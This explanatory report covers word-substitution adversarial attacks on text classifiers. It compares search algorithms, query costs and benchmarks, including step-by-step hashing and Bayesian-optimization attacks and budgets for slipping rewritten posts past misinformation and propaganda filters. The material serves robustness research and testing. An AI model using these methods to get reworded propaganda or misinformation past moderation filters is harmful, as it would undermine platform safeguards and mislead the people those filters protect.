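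On Yelp with embedding substitutes, beam search with width 8 fooled BERT on 32 more texts than greedy search, a gap of 3.2 points. The standard error of this gap is 0.6 points if beam search succeeded on every text that greedy search did, and 1.0 points if only beam search succeeded on 62 texts and only greedy search on 30. The gap is at least three times the standard error in both cases, so it is probably real.

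The same comparison on MR is less certain because the beam led by only six texts, 109 to 103. If the beam succeeded on six texts that greedy search missed, and greedy search succeeded on none that the beam missed, two equally good searches would produce a split that uneven by chance about 3% of the time. If the split was seven to one, the probability is 7%. Yoo and colleagues report only the total for each search, so the actual split is unknown.

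Randomness in the population-based searches is a further source of error. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, ran the swarm and the genetic algorithm ten times each. The standard deviation of the success rate was less than half a point for the swarm, while for the genetic algorithm it was 0.5 points on IMDB and 1.1 on SNLI. These experiments used between 1,180 and 2,719 texts, and with only 500, a standard deviation of 1.1 points would grow to about 2.2 if the outcomes on different texts vary independently. The success rates of the beam of width 8, the genetic algorithm and the swarm against BERT on MR were never more than 2.4 points apart, so their order there means little.

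Neither calculation predicts how the searches would perform against another victim model. On Yelp with embedding substitutes, the swarm search's success rate was 17.3 points higher than random order's against BERT, but only 7.5 points higher against the LSTM.

### Picking substitutes at random

Berger and colleagues question whether the benchmark can distinguish good searches from bad ones. They had set out to adapt zeroth-order optimization, which works well against image classifiers. This method estimates a gradient without access to the model's parameters by making small changes to the input and recording how the output changes.

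Their version for text, DiscreteZOO, works through the words in order of importance. For each word, it queries the victim classifier with a sample of neighbouring words and uses the changes in score to estimate which direction in the vector space raises the score fastest. It then moves the word's vector in that direction and picks the nearest real word. If a sampled neighbour already changes the label, it stops.

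In the benchmark's embedding space, DiscreteZOO fooled BERT on 20.4% of MR texts, almost the same rate as greedy search. Three runs gave the same success rate, although the method samples at random. It sampled up to ten neighbours per word, so it probably tried every permitted substitute each time.

Berger and colleagues then tested much simpler searches. The *random* search goes through the words in random order and tries a randomly chosen substitute for each, keeping it unless the score falls. The *farthest* search tries the permitted substitute farthest from the original word in the vector space, and the *closest* search tries the nearest. All three go through the text once and try only one substitute per word. A fourth search, *repeated random sampling*, keeps going through the text until the label changes or it reaches a maximum number of samples.

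The table shows success rates against BERT at three levels of strictness. The strict setting, which is the benchmark's, requires word similarity and BERTScore to be at least 0.9. The looser setting lowers both minimums to 0.7. The last setting removes all constraints and allows any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours as a substitute.

| Search | MR, 0.9 | MR, 0.7 | MR, none | SNLI, 0.9 | SNLI, 0.7 | SNLI, none |
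|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 11.1% | 27.0% | 55.5% | 7.9% | 32.0% | 58.0% |
| Random | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% | 10.1% | 47.3% | 70.0% |
| Farthest | 12.3% | 36.1% | 78.3% | 11.6% | 57.2% | 81.0% |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% | 18.7% | 84.5% | 99.9% |
| Unknown-token ranking | 17.8% | 78.2% | 99.6% | 19.3% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 84.6% | 100% | 19.8% | 89.1% | 100% |
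| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% | 90.2% | 100% | 20.1% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | not tested | 100% | 20.1% | not tested | 100% |

For the last four searches, the strict columns use figures from the current version of the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues. Some of these differ from the figures in Berger and colleagues. For the swarm on MR, for example, the benchmark lists 21.8% and 2,413 queries, while Berger and colleagues list 22.0% and 2,456.

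Under the strict constraints on MR, repeated random sampling needed only 15 queries on average. Particle swarm optimization used about 160 times as many, and its success rate was 4.5 points higher. Berger and colleagues conclude that the target classifiers are too easy to fool and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

Unlike the other searches, however, repeated random sampling could change the same word several times. The benchmark forbids this, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the attack stronger. The single-pass random search, which followed the benchmark's rule, reached only about half the success rate of the best searches. That rate is high for a search that never compares substitutes, but not high enough to make the other searches redundant.

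### Too few substitutes or too many

Berger and colleagues attribute the small differences under the strict constraints to how few neighbours each word has at the 0.9 similarity threshold, only 0.72 on average. Words with at least one neighbour average 2.63, so about 73% of the 65,713 words in the embedding vocabulary must have none. The benchmark leaves even fewer substitutes than these counts, because the part-of-speech and BERTScore tests remove more.

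If the same averages held for a 20-word review, about five words would have substitutes, typically two or three each. The review would then have between 242 and 1,023 changed versions, few enough for an attacker to query them all. With 50 neighbours for every word, it would have about 10^34 versions. This is a rough estimate because the averages describe the vocabulary, not the words people use in reviews.

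In such a small space, even a careful search soon runs out of candidates. On MR with embedding substitutes, beam search with width 8, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm search all succeeded on exactly 21.8% of texts. Since the three methods work so differently, this figure is probably close to the share of texts that have any adversarial example in the space, which is the most any search could achieve.

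The explanation does not extend to long texts, which Berger and colleagues did not test. A 152-word Yelp review would have about 41 words with substitutes, giving roughly 10^23 changed versions before the other constraints remove any. The same word-similarity threshold therefore still leaves many versions to search, and on Yelp the swarm's success rate against BERT was 7.7 percentage points higher than that of greedy search.

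Removing the constraints also makes the success rates converge, this time near 100%, because nearly every text then has so many adversarial examples that almost any search with enough attempts will find one. Under the strict constraints, success rates on short texts converge near 20% because most of these texts have no adversarial example to find. A benchmark can avoid this lower limit by using longer texts or allowing more substitutes, but these changes would bring success rates closer to 100%.

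The choice of search matters most in the looser setting on MR, which falls between these limits. Among the benchmark's searches that Berger and colleagues ran in this setting, success rates ranged from 75.6% for PWWS to 90.2% for the beam of width 8, a gap of 14.6 points. For the same searches, the gap was 4.8 points under the strict constraints and 0.4 without constraints. Repeated random sampling came within 3.3 points of greedy search under the strict constraints but trailed it by 20.7 points in the looser setting. These results weaken the claim that simple heuristics are enough, but Berger and colleagues put them in an appendix.

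On SNLI, the success rates of the benchmark's search algorithms differed by at most 3.3 points, even in the looser setting. A sentence of about eight words allows few combinations of substitutions, and a single replacement can often change the label.

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid both limits by using only texts of 10 to 100 words. They argue that comparing searches is meaningless on texts too short to have an adversarial example, and uninformative on very long texts, which any search can attack successfully. But the benchmark's long Yelp reviews still showed clear differences between the searches with embedding and WordNet substitutes, because the constraints kept the success rates well below 100%.

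### The number of changed words

Without constraints, the simple searches match the success rate of the careful ones only by changing far more of the text. On MR, repeated random sampling changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for greedy search. The single-pass random search changed 50.6% and still failed on almost a third of the texts. On SNLI, repeated random sampling changed 16.3% of the words and greedy search 5.9%.

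Many of the random search's successes would therefore not count under a maximum perturbation rate, such as the 25% that Zang and colleagues allowed, while greedy search would lose far fewer. This difference isn't visible when both searches have success rates of nearly 100%, so comparisons without constraints should also report how much of the text each search changed.

The word-similarity threshold of 0.9 matches human judgements of meaning, so the fact that success rates converge under strict constraints does not show that the constraints are wrong. Lowering the threshold gives the search algorithms more substitutions to try, but some of the additional successes may not be real adversarial examples.

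Zang and colleagues loosened the genetic attack's limits on embedding distance and language-model score. On SST-2, its success rate against BERT rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful examples that human raters still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives a valid adversarial example for about 49% of texts before the change and 47% after it. The same calculation for the LSTM gives a rise from 44% to 54%. The success rate therefore rose sharply against both models, while the share of texts with a valid example rose only against the LSTM.

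### When a better search pays off

The search algorithm has the largest effect on the success rate when most texts have an adversarial example but few of the permitted changes lead to one. The effect is larger still when the attack may change only a limited amount of the text. Under both conditions, the main benefit comes from using a search that can choose from all positions again after each change, instead of one that changes words in a fixed order.

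Liu and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They replaced the search in five published attacks with a local search, keeping each attack's substitutes and constraints. The local search can add, undo or swap a replacement, and it always makes the change that raises the score most. They counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. In TextFooler's search space, the local search raised the success rate against BERT on MR from 78.6% to 92.9%. In the PWWS search space, it raised the rate by 3 to 8 points on IMDB and AG News.

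The local search gained almost nothing over the swarm, which already reconsiders earlier choices. Their success rates differed by between −0.6 and +1.9 points in all six combinations of victim and dataset. Liu and colleagues checked 300 texts for submodularity, the property behind the guarantee for greedy search, and found it in only one.

Changing only the order in which an attack replaces words makes little difference to its success rate if it can change as many words as it needs. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, compared twelve ways of choosing which word to replace next, using WordNet substitutes and the same 1,000 texts from each dataset. One method removes each word in turn to find the most important one. Others remove larger parts of the text, then search within the part that matters most. All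 twelve use the same replacement step, and none limits the number of changed words.

Against Llama 3, a much larger model than BERT, all twelve methods succeeded on 97% to 100% of IMDB reviews and on 66% to 69% of AG News items. The upper limit of 100% could explain the close agreement on IMDB, but not the agreement on AG News or the agreement against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, where all the methods succeeded on 70% or 71% of IMDB reviews. Exceptions included one combined method that succeeded on only 69% of IMDB reviews against GPT-2, while the others succeeded on at least 90%. For most models, though, the methods differed more in the number of queries they needed than in success rate. Against Llama 3 on IMDB, the average ranged from 415 to 581 queries per successful attack.

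## What a success costs, and success under a fixed budget

Query counts from different papers are often not comparable, because researchers average over different sets of texts. Yoo and colleagues average over successful attacks only, and Belde and colleagues still did so in 2025. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) average over every text they attacked, including those where the search failed.

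A failed search usually takes more queries than a successful one, because it runs until it has no options left. An average over successes alone therefore understates the number of queries an attack uses per text. For PWWS against BERT on AG News, Lee and colleagues report an average of 367 queries over all attacked texts and 311 over the texts on which both PWWS and their own attack succeeded. The second group includes 262 of PWWS's 267 successes, so 311 is close to its average over all successes.

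Neither number is the price of one adversarial example. The attacker also pays for the failures, which produce nothing.

### Cost per success

Suppose an attacker tries N texts and succeeds on a share s of them, using an average of q_s queries on each success and q_f on each failure. The total is N × (s·q_s + (1 − s)·q_f) queries, and it yields s × N successes. Dividing one by the other gives

cost per success = (s·q_s + (1 − s)·q_f) / s = q_s + ((1 − s)/s) × q_f

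If s = 0.5, q_s = 100 and q_f = 400, the attack uses an average of 100 + 400 = 500 queries per success, including those used on failures. A paper could also correctly report 100 queries (the average over successes) or 250 (the average over all texts).

An attack with success rate s has (1 − s)/s failures per success, which is one ninth at 90%, one at 50% and four at 20%. In the benchmark, attacks on BERT that used embedding substitutes succeeded on only about 20% of MR texts, so failures probably account for most of the queries there.

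The numerator of the formula is the average number of queries over all texts, so dividing that average by the success rate gives the number of queries per success. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, PWWS averaged 367 queries over all texts and succeeded on 57.1% of them, so it used about 643 queries per success, more than twice its average over successes. Their own attack averaged 217 queries and succeeded on 77.4% of texts, so it used about 280 per success. The same calculation is impossible for the benchmark because Yoo and colleagues' tables do not give q_f.

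Two searches can swap rank when the queries used on failures are counted toward each success. In an invented example, search A is the one above, which uses 500 queries per success. Search B succeeds on 80% of texts and uses 200 queries on a success and 600 on a failure. B averages more queries than A both over successes (200 against 100) and over all texts (280 against 250). But B has only one failure for every four successes, so its total per success is 200 + 0.25 × 600 = 350 queries.

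An attacker who doesn't care which texts succeed can also save queries by giving up early. Suppose search A stops after 150 queries, which lowers its success rate from 50% to 45% and the average length of a successful attack from 100 queries to 80. Each failure now uses 150 queries instead of 400, so the average number of queries per success, including those spent on failures, falls from 500 to 80 + (0.55/0.45) × 150, or about 263.

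### Time that query counts leave out

Query counts exclude the time an attack spends on constraint checks. In two of the benchmark's three search spaces, a candidate must pass a BERTScore test, which runs a BERT-type network over the text. When the victim is also BERT, one check may take about as long as a query. If three in four candidates fail the test, the attacker runs four checks for every query.

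Some searches also do a lot of computing between queries. Lee and colleagues' attack fits a statistical model to the results of past queries, and the time each fit takes grows with the cube of the number of queries. To limit that time, they work on one block of the text at a time and fit the model to a sample of the past results. With these measures, their attack used fewer queries and less running time than PWWS against XLNet-large, a transformer bigger than BERT-base, on Yelp.

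Fazla and colleagues report that BeamAttack took from 1.5 seconds per text against an LSTM on propaganda to 144 seconds per text against RoBERTa on news articles. At the slower rate, attacking all 400 or so articles took 16 hours.

For an attacker who pays a cloud service for each query, the query count may still be the best single measure of cost. A developer who attacks their own model runs the victim, the checks and the search on the same hardware, so total running time matters more.

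### Success at each budget

Yoo and colleagues also calculated each search's success rate under fixed budgets of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. This avoids the choice between averages, because a text that would need more queries than the budget allows counts as a failure.

On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods reach fairly high success rates with few queries. Greedy and beam search overtake them as the budget grows, while the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm lag behind. Even the largest budget, 20,000 queries, is too small for some of the swarm's successful attacks on Yelp, because those on BERT averaged 20,279 queries with embedding substitutes and 62,346 with HowNet substitutes.

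At the smallest budgets, random order and the gradient ranking do better than the unknown-token and deletion rankings, because those two must first query the classifier once per word. Once the budget covers those queries, the unknown-token and deletion rankings both beat random order.

Text length determines how long the ranking methods stay ahead. Greedy search changed about 3.4% of the words in Yelp reviews and 7.3% in MR reviews when it attacked BERT with embedding substitutes. That is about five words in a 152-word review and one or two in a 20-word review. With three substitutes per word, greedy search needs

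3 × (152 + 151 + 150 + 149 + 148) = 2,250 queries

to change five words in the long review, and 3 × (20 + 19) = 117 to change two in the short one. A ranked search reaches the end of its list after at most 608 queries on the long review and 80 on the short one. It can therefore finish more than 1,600 queries before greedy search on the long review, but only 37 before it on the short one. Length has a double effect, since a longer text makes each greedy round more expensive and usually requires more rounds.

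On SNLI, Yoo and colleagues found that ranking words did not save more queries than it used. The averages for successful attacks on BERT suggest that this holds for embedding and WordNet substitutes but not for HowNet, which supplies more substitutes. With HowNet, greedy search averaged 77 queries, while search with the unknown-token ranking averaged 47.

### The price of one more success

A larger budget can raise the success rate, but each additional success tends to take more queries than the last. The table compares four searches against BERT on Yelp with embedding substitutes. The third and fourth columns use Yoo and colleagues' averages over successful attacks only.

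| Change of search | Gain in success rate | Extra queries | Extra queries per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-token ranking to greedy | 6.3 points | 623 | 99 |
| Greedy to beam, width 8 | 3.2 points | 4,736 | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8, to particle swarm | 4.5 points | 14,733 | 3,274 |

These figures leave out most of the texts, since even the swarm failed on more than half of the reviews. If failed searches used as many queries on average as successful ones, attacking 1,000 reviews would take roughly 187,000 queries with the ranking and 810,000 with greedy search. The extra 623,000 queries would fool BERT on 63 more reviews, or about 9,900 queries for each additional success. Each of the next 32 successes, from beam search, would take 148,000 more queries, and each of the 45 after that, from the swarm, about 327,000. Failed searches probably used more queries than successful ones, so the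 real totals were probably higher.

The lower of the cloud prices in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* is 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that price, one additional success would cost about $5 with greedy search, $74 with beam search and $164 with the swarm. The price is for texts of 500 characters, and an average Yelp review is longer.

Some searches missing from the table gain more success per extra query than those in it, and others gain less. PWWS gained 2.1 points over the unknown-token ranking with only 72 more queries. The genetic algorithm used six times as many queries as greedy search and succeeded less often. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 took about 3,800 extra queries per point gained, which is more than the swarm used per point in the table.

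The number of extra queries needed to gain a point of success also depends on how many texts the attack has yet to fool the classifier on. With HowNet substitutes on Yelp, the ranking already fooled BERT on 92.3% of reviews. Switching to greedy search gained 0.9 points and took 3,324 more queries, about 37 times as many per point as with embedding substitutes. On MR with embedding substitutes, the same switch gained 2.8 points with 7 more queries. A beam of width 8 gained another 1.2 points with 140 more, and the swarm then used a further 2,238 with no further gain.

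### Fewer changed words

Extra queries can also produce adversarial examples that stay closer to the original. For BERT on Yelp with embedding substitutes, Yoo and colleagues measured the quality of the examples on reviews that every search had attacked successfully:

| Search | Words changed | Similarity to original | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-token ranking | 6.48% | 0.930 | 43.5% |
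| PWWS | 4.36% | 0.942 | 27.3% |
| Greedy | 3.41% | 0.948 | 21.5% |
| Beam, width 8 | 3.20% | 0.950 | 20.1% |
| Particle swarm | 6.61% | 0.929 | 47.3% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2, so a large rise suggests awkward wording. The similarity score comes from the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses.

In a 152-word review, these rates correspond to about ten changed words for the ranking and five for greedy search. Each additional replacement could spoil the meaning. If each substitute had an independent 90% chance of being acceptable (an invented figure), all five would be acceptable in 59% of reviews and all ten in 35%. A search with fewer successes could therefore still produce more valid examples.

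Beam search changed only slightly fewer words than greedy search, though it used almost seven times as many queries. The swarm used the most queries and changed the most words, probably because its random mutations and copying introduce unnecessary replacements. PWWS may offer the best trade-off between queries and changed words, since it changed a third fewer words than the unknown-token ranking while using 72 more queries.

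The choice of search makes less difference on short texts. On SNLI with embedding substitutes, all four searches in the earlier table changed between 5.6% and 6.6% of the words.

### What budget is realistic?

Social media companies use text classifiers to filter posts, and someone spreading misinformation might reword a post until it gets through. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that simulates this situation. It covers propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news.

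BODEGA records the number of queries but does not cap it. The BODEGA paper argues that no single limit would suit every service, since some allow very few submissions and others allow many. An attacker who knows the victim's training data could also train a substitute classifier and query it without limit. But the paper acknowledges that platforms do not currently give attackers unlimited queries or numerical scores.

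The table gives some BODEGA results, averaged over four victims: an LSTM, BERT and two versions of Gemma, a larger language model. BERT-ATTACK ranks words by how much masking each one changes the victim's output, then takes substitutes from BERT. The success rate counts any change in the victim's answer, even from wrong to right. BODEGA averages queries over all texts, so dividing that average by the success rate gives the approximate number of queries per success.

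| Attack | Propaganda: success | Average queries | Cost per success | News: success | Average queries | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72% | 62 | 86 | 77% | 793 | 1,030 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 72% | 76 | 106 | 90% | 910 | 1,011 |
| PWWS | 74% | 132 | 179 | 79% | 2,052 | 2,597 |
| Genetic algorithm | 84% | 887 | 1,055 | 81% | 1,741 | 2,149 |
| Particle swarm | 68% | 100 | 146 | 40% | 309 | 773 |

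The attacks use different substitutes and constraints, so the table is not a fair comparison of search algorithms. It does show that an average query count can make a search that often fails look too efficient. On news articles, the swarm's average was 61% lower than TextFooler's, but its number of queries per success was only 25% lower. The swarm's query counts are also far below the tens of thousands in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. BODEGA runs the attacks with the default settings of a different library, OpenAttack, and those settings or the library's code could explain much of the difference.

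Two of BODEGA's creators later helped to add a cap on queries. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) usually limits attacks to 50 queries per text. The researchers based this limit on estimates from the help pages of post-scheduling tools that social networks allow a user 10 to 100 posts a day.

Official limits can be higher or lower than such estimates, and they change. X, formerly Twitter, now lists a limit of 50 original posts and 200 replies a day for unverified accounts. According to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*, the previous limit was 2,400 posts. The 50-query cap therefore matches X's current limit on original posts but was far below the limit in force when the researchers chose it.

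Fifty queries are sometimes enough to attack a single sentence successfully. In one BODEGA example, BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions of a sentence about "the hysteria of the left" before it replaced "Despite" with "Given" and an LSTM stopped classifying the sentence as propaganda. Longer texts are much harder to attack within a fifty-query cap. The next table gives success rates against BERT, with the uncapped rates taken from Fazla and colleagues' comparison.

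| Task | Average words | BERT-ATTACK, no cap | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | BERT-ATTACK in random order, 50 queries | BeamAttack, no cap | BeamAttack, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 70% | 35% | 35% | 98% | 24% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 77% | 31% | 17% | 100% | 10% |
| Rumours | 320 | 44% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| News | 709 | 96% | 0% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

The capped and uncapped experiments differed in some details. For example, Przybyła and colleagues ran BeamAttack with a narrower beam to suit the cap, and they say further tuning might help it. But these differences are unlikely to explain why the success rates fell from 96% or 100% to zero. Both attacks rank the words before replacing any, and 50 queries are too few to rank the words in a 709-word article. Random order needs no ranking queries, so it still succeeded on 11% of the articles. On the much shorter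 fact-checking texts, where BERT-ATTACK could often finish its ranking, it succeeded nearly twice as often as random order.

The same team also tested caps of 10, 100 and 250 queries. Their own attack, which uses rewordings from a large language model, did better than the others at caps of up to 100. BeamAttack's wider search had an advantage only at 250. Yoo and colleagues similarly found that more thorough searches needed a larger budget to outperform the others.

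A cap of 50 queries is 1/400 of the largest budget Yoo and colleagues considered for Yelp. If each query were a post from an account limited to 50 posts a day, a successful attack on BERT with embedding substitutes on Yelp would take an average of 4 days with the unknown-token ranking, 17 with greedy search, 111 with a beam of width 8 and 406 with the swarm. These averages exclude failed attacks. On MR, a successful attack would take an average of 28 queries with the ranking and 35 with greedy search, both within one day's limit, while the beam would need four days.

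A posting limit is only a rough guide to a query budget. An attacker could use several accounts or continue for several days, but a platform might block an account long before it reached the limit. A platform would also normally reveal only whether it had accepted a post, whereas the capped experiments gave the attacker a score. Przybyła and colleagues deliberately kept the scores so that companies could test their filters without the researchers giving attackers a ready-made tool. Researchers who assume label-only access now use budgets of a similar size. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares attacks under a budget of 100 queries.

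These caps don't limit an attacker who has a copy of the filter or a good substitute for it. The attacker can run beam search or the swarm on their own computer for as long as they like and post only the finished text, although text that fools a substitute may not fool the real filter. The filter's developer also has unlimited access, and can use an uncapped attack to find weaknesses that an outsider with 50 queries would probably miss.

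## Score-based searches built to save queries

On a long review, a ranked search makes one query per word before it replaces anything, and PWWS also tries every substitute for every word. Many of these queries return almost the same score. Two attacks, from 2021 and 2022, save queries by predicting some of the results, though both still need access to the classifier's scores. Both teams compared their search with those of older attacks, using each older attack's own substitutes, so a difference in success should come from the search rather than the search space.

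### Querying one candidate per group

Maheshwary and colleagues kept the two stages of a ranked search and changed only the ranking. Their 2021 attack scores each word by multiplying two numbers:

score_i = α_i × P_i

The first, α_i, is an attention weight. The attacker trains a separate network on a different dataset, and this network weights each word by how much it contributes to the classification. One pass computes the weights for the whole text without querying the victim.

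The second number, P_i, estimates the largest fall in the true class's probability that any substitute for word i can cause. PWWS measures this fall by querying every substitute. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack queries only some of them, which it picks by locality-sensitive hashing, a method that tends to give similar vectors the same short code. For each word, it goes through these steps:

1. Put each substitute into the original text and discard any version that fails a constraint.
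2. Turn each remaining version into a vector v with a sentence encoder.
3. Draw five random directions. For each direction r, write 1 if r · v is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The five digits are the version's code.
4. Group the versions that share a code, and query one version at random from each group.
5. Take the largest fall in probability among these queries as P_i.

A random direction separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so the two share a five-digit code with probability (1 − θ/π)^5, which is 59% at 18 degrees. The attack draws 15 sets of directions but uses only the set that produces the fewest groups. Its chance of separating two vectors at 18 degrees is therefore higher than the chance that all 15 sets would separate them, which is (1 − 0.59)^15, or about two in a million. Maheshwary and colleagues cite this kind of limit, which understates the real chance, as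 evidence that hashing rarely separates similar texts.

In the toy case of ten words with three substitutes each, PWWS needs 40 queries for its ranking. If each word's substitutes fell into two groups, hashing would need 20. A group may contain both a strong and a weak substitute, and the attack may query only the weak one. The word may then be ranked too low, but the second stage still tries every substitute for each word it reaches.

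The table shows success rates against BERT on IMDB, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search space | Older search | Attention and hashing |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS (WordNet) | 97.5% (1,584) | 96.4% (563) |
| TextFooler (embeddings) | 98.8% (1,130) | 98.4% (750) |
| Genetic attack (embeddings) | 66.3% (7,945) | 71.1% (379) |
| Particle swarm (HowNet) | 99.0% (81,351) | 97.4% (737) |

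Maheshwary and colleagues report an average query reduction of 75%, but this figure depends heavily on comparisons with the two population-based searches, which use very many queries. TextFooler's ranking already uses few queries, and the reduction against it was 34% on IMDB and only 12% on MNLI, an entailment dataset with much shorter texts. In the PWWS search space, the new ranking also changed more of the words, 7.5% compared with 5.2%. In a 215-word review, that is about 16 words instead of 11.

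### What the ranking adds

To find out what each part contributes, the team removed the attention weights, the hashing or both. These are the results against BERT on IMDB in the PWWS space:

| Ranking | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

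Random order used fewer queries than the full method and about a third as many as PWWS. An attacker could therefore get the whole reduction in queries over PWWS without ranking the words. Adding attention and hashing raised the success rate by nearly six points and changed far fewer words, while using only 55 more queries.

Attention alone used 343 more queries than random order, which is puzzling because attention weights require no queries to the victim model and this version changed fewer words. Maheshwary and colleagues credit hashing with removing near-duplicates, but that doesn't explain the extra queries.

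The team also tested fixed budgets on 500 texts from each dataset, again in the PWWS space. With 1,000 queries per text, their attack fooled each victim on at least 200 more IMDB reviews and 100 more Yelp reviews than the best older search. One would expect a large gap on IMDB, because this budget lies between the two methods' average query counts against BERT, 563 and 1,584. Random order would probably have done well at 1,000 queries too, since its successful attacks averaged about half that many.

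### Predicting the victim's scores

Lee and colleagues replace the fixed ranking with Bayesian optimization, a search method for problems where each trial uses a lot of resources. The attacker fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results of past queries. The surrogate predicts the score of any untried text and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The attacker then queries the text that seems most likely to improve the attack.

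The score is the victim's output for the most likely wrong class minus its output for the true class. The label changes when this difference reaches zero, however many classes there are.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of a new text from the scores of similar texts. A formula called the kernel defines how similar two texts s and s' are:

K(s, s') = σ² × Π_i exp(−d_i / β_i)

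Here d_i is 0 if the two texts have the same word at position i and 1 otherwise. The product runs over all positions, σ² sets the overall scale, and the attack estimates a separate β_i for each position from the queries so far. A small β_i means that changing the word at that position can change the score a lot.

Suppose β is 0.5 for the first word of "great fun" and 5 for the second. Leaving out σ², two texts that differ only in the first word have a similarity of e^(−2), or 0.14, and two that differ only in the second have a similarity of e^(−0.2), or 0.82. The score of "terrific fun" is then a good guide to the score of "terrific entertainment" but a poor guide to that of "tremendous fun". The kernel depends only on whether two words are the same, so the closeness in meaning of "terrific" and "tremendous" does not raise the similarity.

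To choose the next query, the attack calculates each candidate's expected improvement:

EI(s) = E[max(g(s) − g*, 0)]

where g(s) is the unknown score of text s and g* is the best score so far. Suppose the best score is −0.50. One candidate has a predicted score of −0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has −0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected improvement is about 0.001 for the first and 0.038 for the second. The second has the lower prediction but a much better chance of a large gain.

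### One block at a time

A long review has too many combinations for a surrogate to cover with a few hundred queries. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the text into blocks of 40 words and search them in turn:

1. Delete each block from the text, query the result, and order the blocks by how much the score changes.
2. In the first block, query some random combinations of substitutes and fit the surrogate to the results.
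3. List the texts that differ from the best text so far by one word in this block. Choose four that have a high expected improvement and are not too alike, and query them.
4. Refit the surrogate and repeat step 3 until the label changes or the block has used its allowance, which is one query for each substitute in the block.
5. Move to the next block. After the last one, reorder the blocks by the sum of 1/β_i over their positions and start again.

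A 215-word review has six blocks, so the first ordering takes six queries. A deletion ranking would take 215.

The list in step 3 includes texts in which an already replaced word gets a different substitute or is changed back to the original. The Bayesian search can therefore move from "terrific entertainment", where greedy search got stuck, to "tremendous entertainment", which fooled the victim. Every substitute still comes from the original word's list, so revising a choice does not take the text further from its original meaning.

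A ranked search can visit only a small part of the search space. In the toy case, it can try at most 30 of the 1,048,575 changed texts, because it fixes its choice for each word before moving to the next. Lee and colleagues say that ranked attacks have a smaller search space, but in this report's terms the space is the same.

Once the attack has fooled the victim, a final stage tries to reduce the number of changed words. It looks for another adversarial text that has fewer changed words and differs from the current one in at most two positions. Each time it finds one, it restarts from that text with a new budget of 20 to 200 queries.

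The final stage accounts for many of the attack's queries. Against BERT with WordNet substitutes, the attack needed 25 queries on MR without this stage and 94 with it, and 124 and 217 on AG News. An attacker who only wants to change the label could skip it, but the adversarial text might then contain many unnecessary changes. In a test on protein sequences, the stage reduced the share of changed positions from 9.3% to 2.3%.

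### Higher success or lower cost

Lee and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each dataset. The table gives results against BERT, with the average number of queries over all attacked texts in brackets.

| Dataset | Substitutes | Older search | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | WordNet | PWWS: 57.1% (367) | 77.4% (217) |
| AG News | Embeddings | TextFooler: 84.7% (346) | 96.0% (154) |
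| AG News | HowNet | Particle swarm: 67.2% (65,860) | 70.8% (5,176) |
| IMDB | WordNet | PWWS: 97.6% (1,672) | 99.6% (449) |
| IMDB | Embeddings | TextFooler: 99.1% (712) | 99.6% (339) |
| IMDB | HowNet | Particle swarm: 100% (113,343) | 100% (352) |

The 20-point gap on AG News with WordNet substitutes has a standard error of about two points, so it is not due to chance. The Bayesian search fooled BERT on 101 texts where PWWS failed, and PWWS fooled it on only five where the Bayesian search failed.

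On IMDB with HowNet substitutes, both searches always succeeded and differed only in how many queries they used. The swarm used 322 times as many, but it is a baseline that needs exceptionally many queries on long texts. With the same substitutes, the attention-and-hashing attack succeeded on 98.7% of reviews with 640 queries, while the Bayesian search, with a larger allowance for its final stage, succeeded on 99.8% with 411, about a third fewer.

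These results support the claim that the choice of search hardly affects the success rate only for comparisons with the swarm, which can also revise its earlier choices. The two searches had identical success rates in six of nine comparisons and never differed by more than 3.6 points. Both had probably found nearly all the adversarial examples in those search spaces. PWWS and TextFooler, which never revise a substitution, fell much further behind whenever the victim was hard to fool.

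A weak search can distort a comparison between victim models. On Yelp with WordNet substitutes, PWWS fooled BERT-base on 94.3% of texts and BERT-large on 75.1%. A researcher who used only PWWS would conclude that the larger model was far more robust. The Bayesian search fooled them on 99.2% and 94.7% of texts, so most of the apparent difference in robustness came from the limits of PWWS.

Neither team compared its method with beam search or with a greedy search that reconsiders every position in each round. A much simpler algorithm might therefore gain some of the 20 points on AG News. The teams also did not use the strict similarity limits of Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, under which many short texts have no adversarial example. The PWWS space requires only that a substitute be the same part of speech as the original word.

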